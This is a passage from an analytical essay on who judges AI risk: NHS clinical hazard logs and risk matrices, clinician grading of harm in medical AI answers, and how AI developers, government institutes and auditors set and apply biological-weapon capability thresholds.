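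NHS Digital's clinical safety team chose the participants and reports and carried out the reviews, so the sample may not be typical. The team also helped to run the system it was examining, which makes its criticisms more credible than its praise. One of its members, Sean White, came to a similar view in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019), arguing that people don't understand the concept of a hazard well and that their descriptions rarely capture what could happen to a patient. He proposes describing the harm and the point in the patient's care where it would occur.

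Habli and colleagues cite some evidence on how often faults lead to injury, from a review of 850 software safety events reported in England between 2005 and 2011. Of these, 68% were hazardous and 3% were associated with patient harm, including three deaths. There was roughly one harmful event for every 23 hazardous ones. This ratio isn't an estimate of P2, because staff are probably more likely to report an injury than a fault that hurt nobody, and they may not realise that software contributed to an injury.

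None of this shows whether hazard logs prevent injuries. They can't where nobody keeps them properly, and compliance is patchy. The 11 focus groups NHS England held in 2025 consistently found the existing ways of enforcing the standards insufficient. In January 2025, Clinical Safety Officers warned in Mediformatica that health organisations' past failures to comply could put patients at risk. Enforcement is stronger in some contracts. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* says suppliers must submit a hazard log and safety case report for review before NHS England authorises release.

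### How a risk matrix turns one risk into three

Assessors usually combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix. This is the one in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

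A rating of 1 is acceptable. A rating of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, and ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. The likelihood levels have no numbers, so "medium", for example, means only "possible".

Suppose each of the five allergy injuries is severe but the patient soon recovers. The matrix classes such an injury as "considerable" if it affects one patient and "major" if it affects several. The chance that any given summary causes an injury is five in a million, which is surely "very low", so the rating is 2. But the chance of at least one injury during the year is over 99%, which is "very high", so the rating becomes 4. If the assessor counts the year's injuries together, the severity becomes "major" and the rating 5. The same tool can get three different ratings because, as one workshop participant put it, there is usually "no denominator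 for likelihood".

In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox made a more general case against such matrices. He showed that they can give very different risks the same rating and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Both problems occur here. Two deaths and 200 deaths are both "catastrophic". A 5% chance of two deaths is "low" and "catastrophic", which gives a 4, while a 40% chance of one death is "medium" and "major", which gives a 3. Yet the first risk means 0.1 expected deaths and the second 0.4. Cox warned that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent events are mild and rare ones severe, as is common in medicine.

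Cox objects that the matrix gets comparisons wrong, so it doesn't help to argue, as some of the workshop participants did, that the matrix is meant to compare risks and not to measure them precisely. A better defence is that good numbers often don't exist, and that a shared matrix at least gives clinicians and engineers a reason to discuss the same hazard. Even then, they could write their best guesses next to the rating. An engineer who thinks a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and a clinician who thinks it is 1 in 20 could both reasonably choose "low" and never find out that they disagree by a factor of 50.

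## Clinicians who grade the harm in AI medical advice

Clinicians can grade the harm in an AI system's individual answers instead of rating the whole product with a word such as "low". Three research teams had clinicians do this in 2025, and each team gave them a different share of the work.

OpenAI's HealthBench is a test of 5,000 health conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with physicians' ratings in 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts.

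| | HealthBench | NOHARM | Consultation notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cases | OpenAI and its physicians | Physicians, from real questions at Stanford | The researchers, mostly from public mock consultations |
| Counted the errors | A language model | Language models | 50 doctors, two for each note |
| Rated the harm | Physicians, by giving points to criteria | Three physicians for each possible action | The doctors, then two of the researchers |
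| Combined the two | A formula that adds up the points | A formula with weights the researchers chose | The researchers, with a risk matrix |

### What the totals hide

Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. Suppose an answer can earn 10, 6 and 4 points for three pieces of good advice, and lose 10 for recommending a dangerous dose. One answer gives the 10-point and 6-point advice but also recommends the dangerous dose, so it earns 6 of 20 points. Another gives only the 6-point advice. Both score 30%, although only the first recommends a dose that could poison someone.

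For NOHARM, eight language models suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 actions. Physicians then rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

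Wu and colleagues calculated an overall score by counting a moderate harm as eight mild ones and a severe harm as 24. They picked these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models, but that is no reason to think that 24 mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. Clinicians or patients could have chosen more meaningful weights.

In the study of consultation notes, doctors looked for hallucinations (statements the transcript didn't support) and omissions. They called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

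| | Errors | Major errors | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be a major error, but omissions still accounted for more than three times as many major errors. An assessor therefore needs both the count and the severity. Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the counts will have changed since, but the severity may have changed less. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital that used the same definition rated ten of 19 hallucinations as major, though the sample is small.

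The researchers then entered the likelihood of an error in a risk matrix like the NHS's. This leaves out P2, the chance that the error goes on to hurt someone, a common mistake in the hazard logs too. The researchers also worked for Tortus AI and were trying to improve its prompts. One prompt change reduced major hallucinations from four to one in 25 notes, but with only five errors in total, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time. More usefully, they had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript. These contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI's notes and fewer omissions.

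### How far clinicians agree

Physicians badly overestimated the chance of pneumonia in a study that could check their estimates against X-rays. Ratings of potential harm usually have nothing to be checked against, so researchers ask instead whether clinicians agree with one another. Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called kappa (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

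A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where an AI tool warns clinicians about possible mistakes. A panel of 108 physicians looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits, and about a quarter of the visits had two raters. Although the physicians had been trained and given worked examples, their agreement beyond chance (κ) on whether there had been an error was only 0.22 to 0.29.

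The physicians disagreed often. They found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits, and at that rate two physicians would agree on 56% of visits by chance. A κ of 0.23 means they agreed on about 66%. So when one physician found a diagnostic error, a second would have confirmed it only about half the time.

The panel can still be useful for comparing two large groups of visits. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had used the AI tool, so random disagreement wouldn't have favoured either group, though it would tend to hide a real difference. But a single physician's opinion is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular piece of advice was harmful.

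Agreement on HealthBench was somewhat better. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they said "yes" 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which makes κ roughly 0.36.

Wu and colleagues report much higher agreement, 95.5%, on actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But they counted three ratings as agreeing if they were within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would count as agreement, though they mean that leaving out the action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The physicians agreed less about how much harm a wrong choice would cause than about what a doctor should do. In 84% of cases at least two ratings were identical and the third was no more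 than one point away, but one point can separate moderate from severe harm.

The researchers, to be cautious, classed a harm as severe only when all three physicians did. If each physician recognises a severe harm 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three will do so only 51% of the time. The study may therefore have classed many severe harms as moderate.

### Noise, specialty or values

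Borgohain and Mariathas used the HealthBench data to examine why physicians disagree. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between the criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from how particular physicians judged particular answers.

Specialty made no detectable difference. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties was significant, and physicians agreed no better when grading in their own field. However, the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

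Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, but in 13% when it was clear. They also disagreed in 13% of cases where the facts were clear but medicine had no settled answer, so real medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians easily agree that nobody knows the answer, but fill in missing facts about a patient in different ways. The experts in SaferAI's pilot had a similar problem when they pictured different criminals. Even so, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

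Most of the rest could be either noise or values. A physician might be strict about emergencies and relaxed about side effects, which would reflect her values without making her stricter overall. Or she might give a different answer if she saw the same case again. Nobody in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so we can't separate the two explanations. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at a certain kind of borderline biopsy reached the same conclusion only 53% of the time, so noise could be a large part of the rest.

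### Language models as graders

Language models agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. On HealthBench, both kinds of agreement range from 55% to 75%, depending on the subject. In NOHARM, the grading models had a κ of 0.80 with physicians, compared with 0.78 between physicians. The NOHARM figures are high because graders only had to identify the actions in an answer, since physicians had already rated how harmful each action was.

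On the harder task of finding errors in the Penda records, two OpenAI models also matched the physicians slightly better than the physicians matched each other. A model can do this by being more consistent than the physicians, without being a better judge. Suppose each physician independently gives the usual answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Two physicians will then agree 68% of the time, while a model that always gives the usual answer will agree with each of them 80% of the time, even if the usual answer is wrong.

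The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from Penda's AI tool than the physicians' ratings did. The tool reduced treatment errors by 13% according to the physicians' ratings and by 22% according to GPT-4.1's. Disagreement among the physicians may have hidden part of the real effect. Alternatively, clinicians who used the tool, which is based on an OpenAI model, may have learned to write notes that OpenAI models rate highly. Only the second explanation would be a reason to distrust GPT-4.1's figure, and agreement on individual cases can't show which explanation is right.

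Models seem much less reliable when they have to judge severity themselves. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different language models scored the same material and showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.04 on a scale similar to κ). It makes sense for physicians to rate the harm once and for models to do the repetitive matching.

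Those ratings also stay useful longer than any test result because they apply to actions rather than to a particular AI system. Researchers can score a new model without asking the physicians again. However, NOHARM scores only recommendations that match its list, so a new model could suggest something dangerous that nobody anticipated and lose no points.

### Whether more capable models do less harm

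Capability tests are a useful guide to the harm in AI medical advice but a poor substitute for measuring it. NOHARM's first version, from December 2025, reported correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between models' safety scores and their results on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge. Squaring those correlations suggests that the existing tests account for about 40% of the variation in safety scores.

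The revised version covers 20 recent or well-known language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Wu and colleagues tested them mainly in May and June 2026. The clinical tools made fewer severe errors than the best general models, so a buyer who looked only at general capability would have missed the safest products.

Part of the gap between knowledge and safety probably comes from how the models write. Most severe errors were omissions, and the grading was strict about actions that an answer implied but didn't state. General models did better when the researchers asked them for complete advice. A model that would recommend a follow-up appointment if asked about one may leave it out to keep the answer short. The omission can still hurt a patient whose doctor relies on the answer, but it is much easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge.

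Outside medicine, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found a weaker connection between capability and avoiding harm. It tests how well models apply human rights to people's circumstances, and scores the two separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model by a wide margin, but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. Knowledge alone may do less to prevent social harms such as stigma than to prevent a wrong dose.

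### Good advice that people don't use

In both kinds of grading, graders assess what the AI system writes and can miss what people do with it. In 2025, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of invented medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

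| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. A capability specialist who tested the models alone would have reported that they nearly always recognised the problem, and a clinician who graded those same answers for harm would have found few missed diagnoses. Neither would have predicted how badly people did, because users often left out important details and didn't always accept correct suggestions.

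The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are well out of date, and a better model might prompt users for the missing details. But doctors still have the problem with newer models. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans for NOHARM cases, with and without GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with it, but still scored below many AI systems alone. Those who consulted it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model. Some may have left out suggestions that seemed too obvious to write down, and the scoring would have counted those omissions as errors.

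### Looking for harm in Nairobi

Korom and colleagues studied an AI tool used in visits with real patients at Penda Health. The tool ran in the background and showed a red warning when it found a serious problem. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. According to the physician panel, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

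About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. The study's figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, so most of those errors didn't stop the patient from recovering. Harm from some errors, such as unnecessary antibiotics, would not show up within a week.

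The patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure of harm. Only about 39% answered the follow-up call. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), presumably because they got the medicine they wanted.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), some of them from Penda, then ran a formal trial with a stricter measure, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. As in the earlier study,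 reviewers thought that clinicians with the tool had recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial supports the view that the tool improved decisions, but it does not show that the tool made patients healthier.

The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). A newer model might give better advice, but that wouldn't help much if clinicians ignored it.

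Nobody linked the tool to any of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions. But a trial of this size can't rule out rare harms. If the tool caused one death in every 5,000 visits, there would still be a 39% chance of no such death in the trial. At that rate, the tool would cause 80 deaths a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

Reviewing individual cases can reveal what comparing averages can't. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the earlier study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have access to the tool, which had been running silently and had produced several red warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels whose clinician did have the tool. It had recommended oxygen, but at that stage of the rollout the warnings didn't always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw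 them.

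## Who decides at AI developers, government institutes and auditors

Penda could look for harm in its patients' records, but a company about to release an AI model has to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon before any such harm has happened. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it couldn't rule out that the model could give such help. Anthropic's documents show fairly clearly who made which judgment, but not what numbers those people had in mind.

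### Who set the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The policy compares what such people could do with the model to what they could do with 2023 online resources, given money and up to a year.

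Anthropic chose which capabilities to prioritise after commissioning research and consulting domain experts, forecasters and other AI companies. Capability specialists, domain practitioners and forecasters therefore all had some influence, but Anthropic's policy doesn't report what any of them estimated or whether they agreed.

Anthropic also wrote a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and where they would need help. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it consulted biosecurity specialists from SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, and a wider group at a meeting of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The people consulted thought AI would mostly add to the risk by helping with long processes over many conversations. The safeguards therefore concentrate on extended help and don't try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Outsiders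 can't check the practitioners' view of how weapons projects fail, because Anthropic withholds the details to avoid encouraging attempts.

### Who ran the tests

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group of its own staff, ran the assessment, but outside biologists wrote or graded much of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the model, gives these results among others:

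| Test | Outside biology expertise | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a bioweapon, with and without AI | Deloitte graded the plans | Up to 2.8 times the score without AI is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times |
| AI completes long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them | Under 50% rules out the threshold; over 80% suggests the model has reached it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
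| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio supplied the test | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions about bioweapons | Deloitte staff wrote them | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |

Deloitte staff also red-teamed the model for three days, trying to get dangerous help from it. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Separately, one bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days red-teaming Opus 4 to test whether it could help experts develop new weapons.

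The planning trial had only eight to ten people in each group. Those without AI averaged 25%, give or take 13 points, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, with the same margin. Within those margins, the ratio of the Opus 4 average to the other could be anywhere from 1.3 (50% against 38%) to 6.3 (76% against 12%). The result was therefore compatible with anything from a comfortable pass to a clear failure.

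The upper limit, five times the control group's score, was also impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score would have been only four times that. Anthropic's alternative limit was a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore show that a model was safe enough or leave the question open, but it couldn't show that a model was dangerous.

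### Who made the decision

The Frontier Red Team wrote a report, and another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, received both documents and made the decision. Neither job requires a background in biology. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, and Kaplan is a theoretical physicist.

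Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Under its policy, the company must act as if a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want weaker safeguards. The decision also depends less on an accurate linking judgment, because doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards.

The test results may have mattered less than the table suggests. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company might remove the safeguards if further testing showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

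Anthropic required the two executives to share a decision to release a model with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before going ahead. The policy gives neither body an explicit veto over a release. It also provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether it reached the right conclusion.

A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models, because holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the officer only approve or reject a report arguing that the model is below the threshold. This job is narrower than designing the tests, but it doesn't remove the incentive, since the same two people also settle any questions about the release.

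The trust has since gained some power. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised it to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These reports estimate the combined risk from all the company's released models. Since July, different reviewers may read different sections, as long as at least one reviewer reads each section. A virologist can therefore review the biology and an AI specialist the rest, but it is possible that no outside reviewer will read the whole argument from capability to harm.

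### The harm judgment inside a threshold

A limit such as 2.8 times looks like a statement about AI, but somebody has to estimate harm before choosing it. Suppose that AI multiplies attackers' chance of success by *u* and changes nothing else. Then

Extra deaths per year = (*u* − 1) × deaths per year without AI

A limit of 2.8 allows extra deaths equal to 1.8 times the number expected without AI. That is 180 more a year if attacks would otherwise kill an average of 100 people, and 3,600 more if they would otherwise kill 2,000, Righetti's median estimate for lone attackers. Calling 2.8 acceptable therefore requires estimating how many people would die without AI and deciding how many extra deaths to tolerate. The system card attributes the limit to a "threat analysis" and gives neither figure.

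An evaluator who compares 2.53 with 2.8 relies on a harm judgment that other people made earlier, rather than making her own, and that judgment may be out of date. For instance, if AI also doubled the number of people who attempt an attack, the same limit would allow 9,200 extra deaths instead of 3,600.

Something similar had already happened with the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's threshold for concern was the experts' average score, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed it and stayed under the weaker safeguards, as did Claude Sonnet 4, which was released with Opus 4. The company gave more weight to other evidence and called the test saturated. That judgment was probably right, since high scores on written questions turned out to be weak evidence of laboratory ability, but it meant that passing the published threshold had no consequence.

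The 2023 baseline is also becoming outdated. A fixed date helps because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could let the risk rise in small steps that never looked alarming. But anyone can now download models that outscore virologists on written questions, so a new model could be far more helpful than the internet of 2023 and still add little to what an attacker already has. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly allowed for this. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

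### A threshold that changed just before a difficult case

Developers can also change thresholds in ways that are too convenient for them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's higher threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-2, used to describe helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the wording to require that a model substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The change was meant to match more closely the threat Anthropic is worried about, and ConductAtlas reports that the company considers it a clarification.

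The next month Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of CB-2. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the old wording, so the model might have crossed the old threshold.

The new wording may still be better. If a shortage of brilliant specialists prevents novel weapons, a threshold based on replacing those specialists is more closely tied to the harm than one based on helping a team that already has experts. But that premise is about weapons programmes, so people who study them should test it. The timing of the change gives outsiders a reason to ask who proposed it and whether anyone independent agreed.

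For Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Specialists sometimes disagree even on simpler questions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, mentions that some of the biology reviewers disputed the claim that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5.

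### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a similar chain of command with a clearer final check. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's biological threshold concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021 rather than 2023. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

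Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) includes a judgment about harm in the threshold itself. A model reaches the first biological level if its help to attackers with low or medium resources would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Test scores alone can't establish this, so the company also sets earlier warning levels that evaluators can measure, and internal governance bodies approve the response. Defining the threshold by harm makes its purpose clearer but the governance bodies' decision harder. At all three companies, domain practitioners supply evidence and advice, and executives or internal committees decide.

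The companies' evidence has differed more than their procedures. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. (OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 was older and isn't in the comparison.) Even so, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

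### What the biology tests leave open

Touzet and colleagues complain that companies treat capability scores as if they were risks, and their complaint applies well to the planning trial. A plan's score of 63% doesn't mean it has a 63% chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so perhaps none would have worked, with or without AI.

Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, all necessary, and the scores are the chance of getting each step right. If the steps are independent, people without AI succeed about once in a million attempts and people with AI about once in a hundred. The scores differ by a factor of 2.5, but the chances of success differ by a factor of about 10,000. If instead one step is impossible for a beginner even with AI, the chance of success is zero in both groups. Both cases are extreme, but they produce the same trial result.

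Anthropic conceded much of this in 2025. It said written trials were much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also depend on materials, practical skill and persistence, and that it was unsure how results would carry over to the real world. It said it had therefore set a cautious limit and was paying for longer studies of laboratory skill. It also said it gave its testing partners the full results, including those too sensitive to publish. These answers are reasonable, but the last one helps only people who trust the partners.

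The tests for CB-2 rely even more on individual opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that this conclusion depends on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons. Two experts took part in the chemical red teaming of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card.

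The reviewers also argue that one automated test may have underestimated Mythos 5.1. People had two to three hours to design an RNA sequence, while the model had about $50 of computing. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. An AI specialist would be more likely than a biologist to notice this problem.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also reported that METR's tests supported its conclusions about AI research. METR specialises in AI capability, the subject Anthropic's own staff know best. Outside checks would probably add more in biology, where the company has to get much of its expertise from elsewhere. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's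 Risk Reports, and the reviewers want a similar review for every major model.

### Government testing institutes

Governments can contribute knowledge that companies aren't allowed to have. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency gives Anthropic only guidance and high-level results. Anthropic runs no such tests itself, so it has to accept the agency's judgment without seeing the reasoning. For chemical risks, Anthropic relied on analysis from the UK AI Security Institute and the American institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

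Both institutes employ AI evaluators but get much of their knowledge of particular dangers from other parts of government. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's scientific laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The American institute formed a taskforce in November 2024 with defence and security agencies, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories. Once the evaluators have found out what a model will do, these partners can say whether it would matter to a weapons programme.

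The published results show little about how this works in particular cases. Two later Claude system cards list biological red teaming with CAISI. One of them also reports testing by the UK institute, in a different part of the document. In the second card, Anthropic lists its other expert red teaming separately from CAISI's, which at least suggests that the government's specialists made their own assessment.

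### What the rules require of assessors

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring both kinds of expertise. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the field at risk, and outside evaluators should have both as well. A team can meet this standard by including an AI specialist and a virologist, so no individual has to know both fields.

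However, that requirement is about testing models. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling to get from test results to harm, but doesn't define it. Jackson and colleagues list the question of who should build and check risk models among the field's open problems.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Neither duty by itself requires a company to consult a biologist. Illinois goes further with a law that *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

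Using independent reviewers addresses the objection about the chief executive's incentives, but it doesn't ensure that they have the right expertise. A compliance auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran its planning trial and sent the results to the right people. But the auditor would need some skill with numbers to notice that no model could have reached the upper limit, and knowledge of bioweapons to judge whether 2.8 was a sensible lower limit.

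Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before they know what standards those controls must meet.

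Auditors can check a company's risk estimate without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe one way to separate these jobs, drawing on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the risk model, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance. Under this system, Anthropic would still have estimated how much Opus 4 could help an attacker, but it would not have chosen how many extra deaths to accept.

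## Separate panels, one joint panel, or assessors who know both fields

An auditor checking a risk estimate has to know who supplied each part of it. The three obvious ways to organise the assessors differ mainly in who makes the linking judgment, the estimate of how much a given AI capability changes the chance of harm.

| | Who makes the linking judgment | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate panels | One panel, usually the practitioners, who take the AI's ability as given | A description of the AI that both panels understand in the same way |
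| One joint panel | Everyone, after AI specialists and practitioners have discussed the whole problem | People who can learn enough from the other profession in the time available |
| Assessors who know both fields | Each assessor alone | Enough such people, with different views |

Nobody seems to have asked all three kinds of group to assess the same AI risk and compared their answers. But two older fields, earthquake engineering and software security, have split their estimates for years, and their experience shows what this requires.

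### How earthquake engineers divide the work

A structural engineer can estimate how likely a building is to collapse without understanding faults. Seismologists estimate how often the ground at the site will shake at each strength, and engineers estimate how likely the building is to fail at each strength. Here is an example with two strengths and invented numbers:

| Shaking | Chance per year (seismologists) | Chance of failure if it happens (engineers) | Yearly chance of failure |
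|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Severe | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Total | | | 0.06% |

The building has a 0.06% chance of failing each year, or about one in 1,700. Real assessments use many more levels of shaking, but the calculation is the same. The seismologists' estimate corresponds to a capability judgment, and the engineers' estimate corresponds to a linking judgment. Someone else could make the harm judgment by estimating how many people a collapse would kill.

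The split works because instruments can measure shaking, for instance as the peak acceleration of the ground, and both professions mean the same thing by a given acceleration. Seismologists can check their work against records of past shaking, and engineers can check theirs by testing parts of buildings on shaking tables and surveying the damage after earthquakes.

The shared measurement must also capture everything about the earthquake that matters to the building. Suppose brief severe shaking brings this building down 20% of the time and prolonged severe shaking 60% of the time. The engineers' 40% is then correct only where half of severe earthquakes are prolonged. At a site where all of them are prolonged, the yearly risk is 0.08% instead of 0.06%. Neither profession has made a mistake about its own subject, but the seismologists reported only acceleration, so the engineers had to assume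 something about duration.

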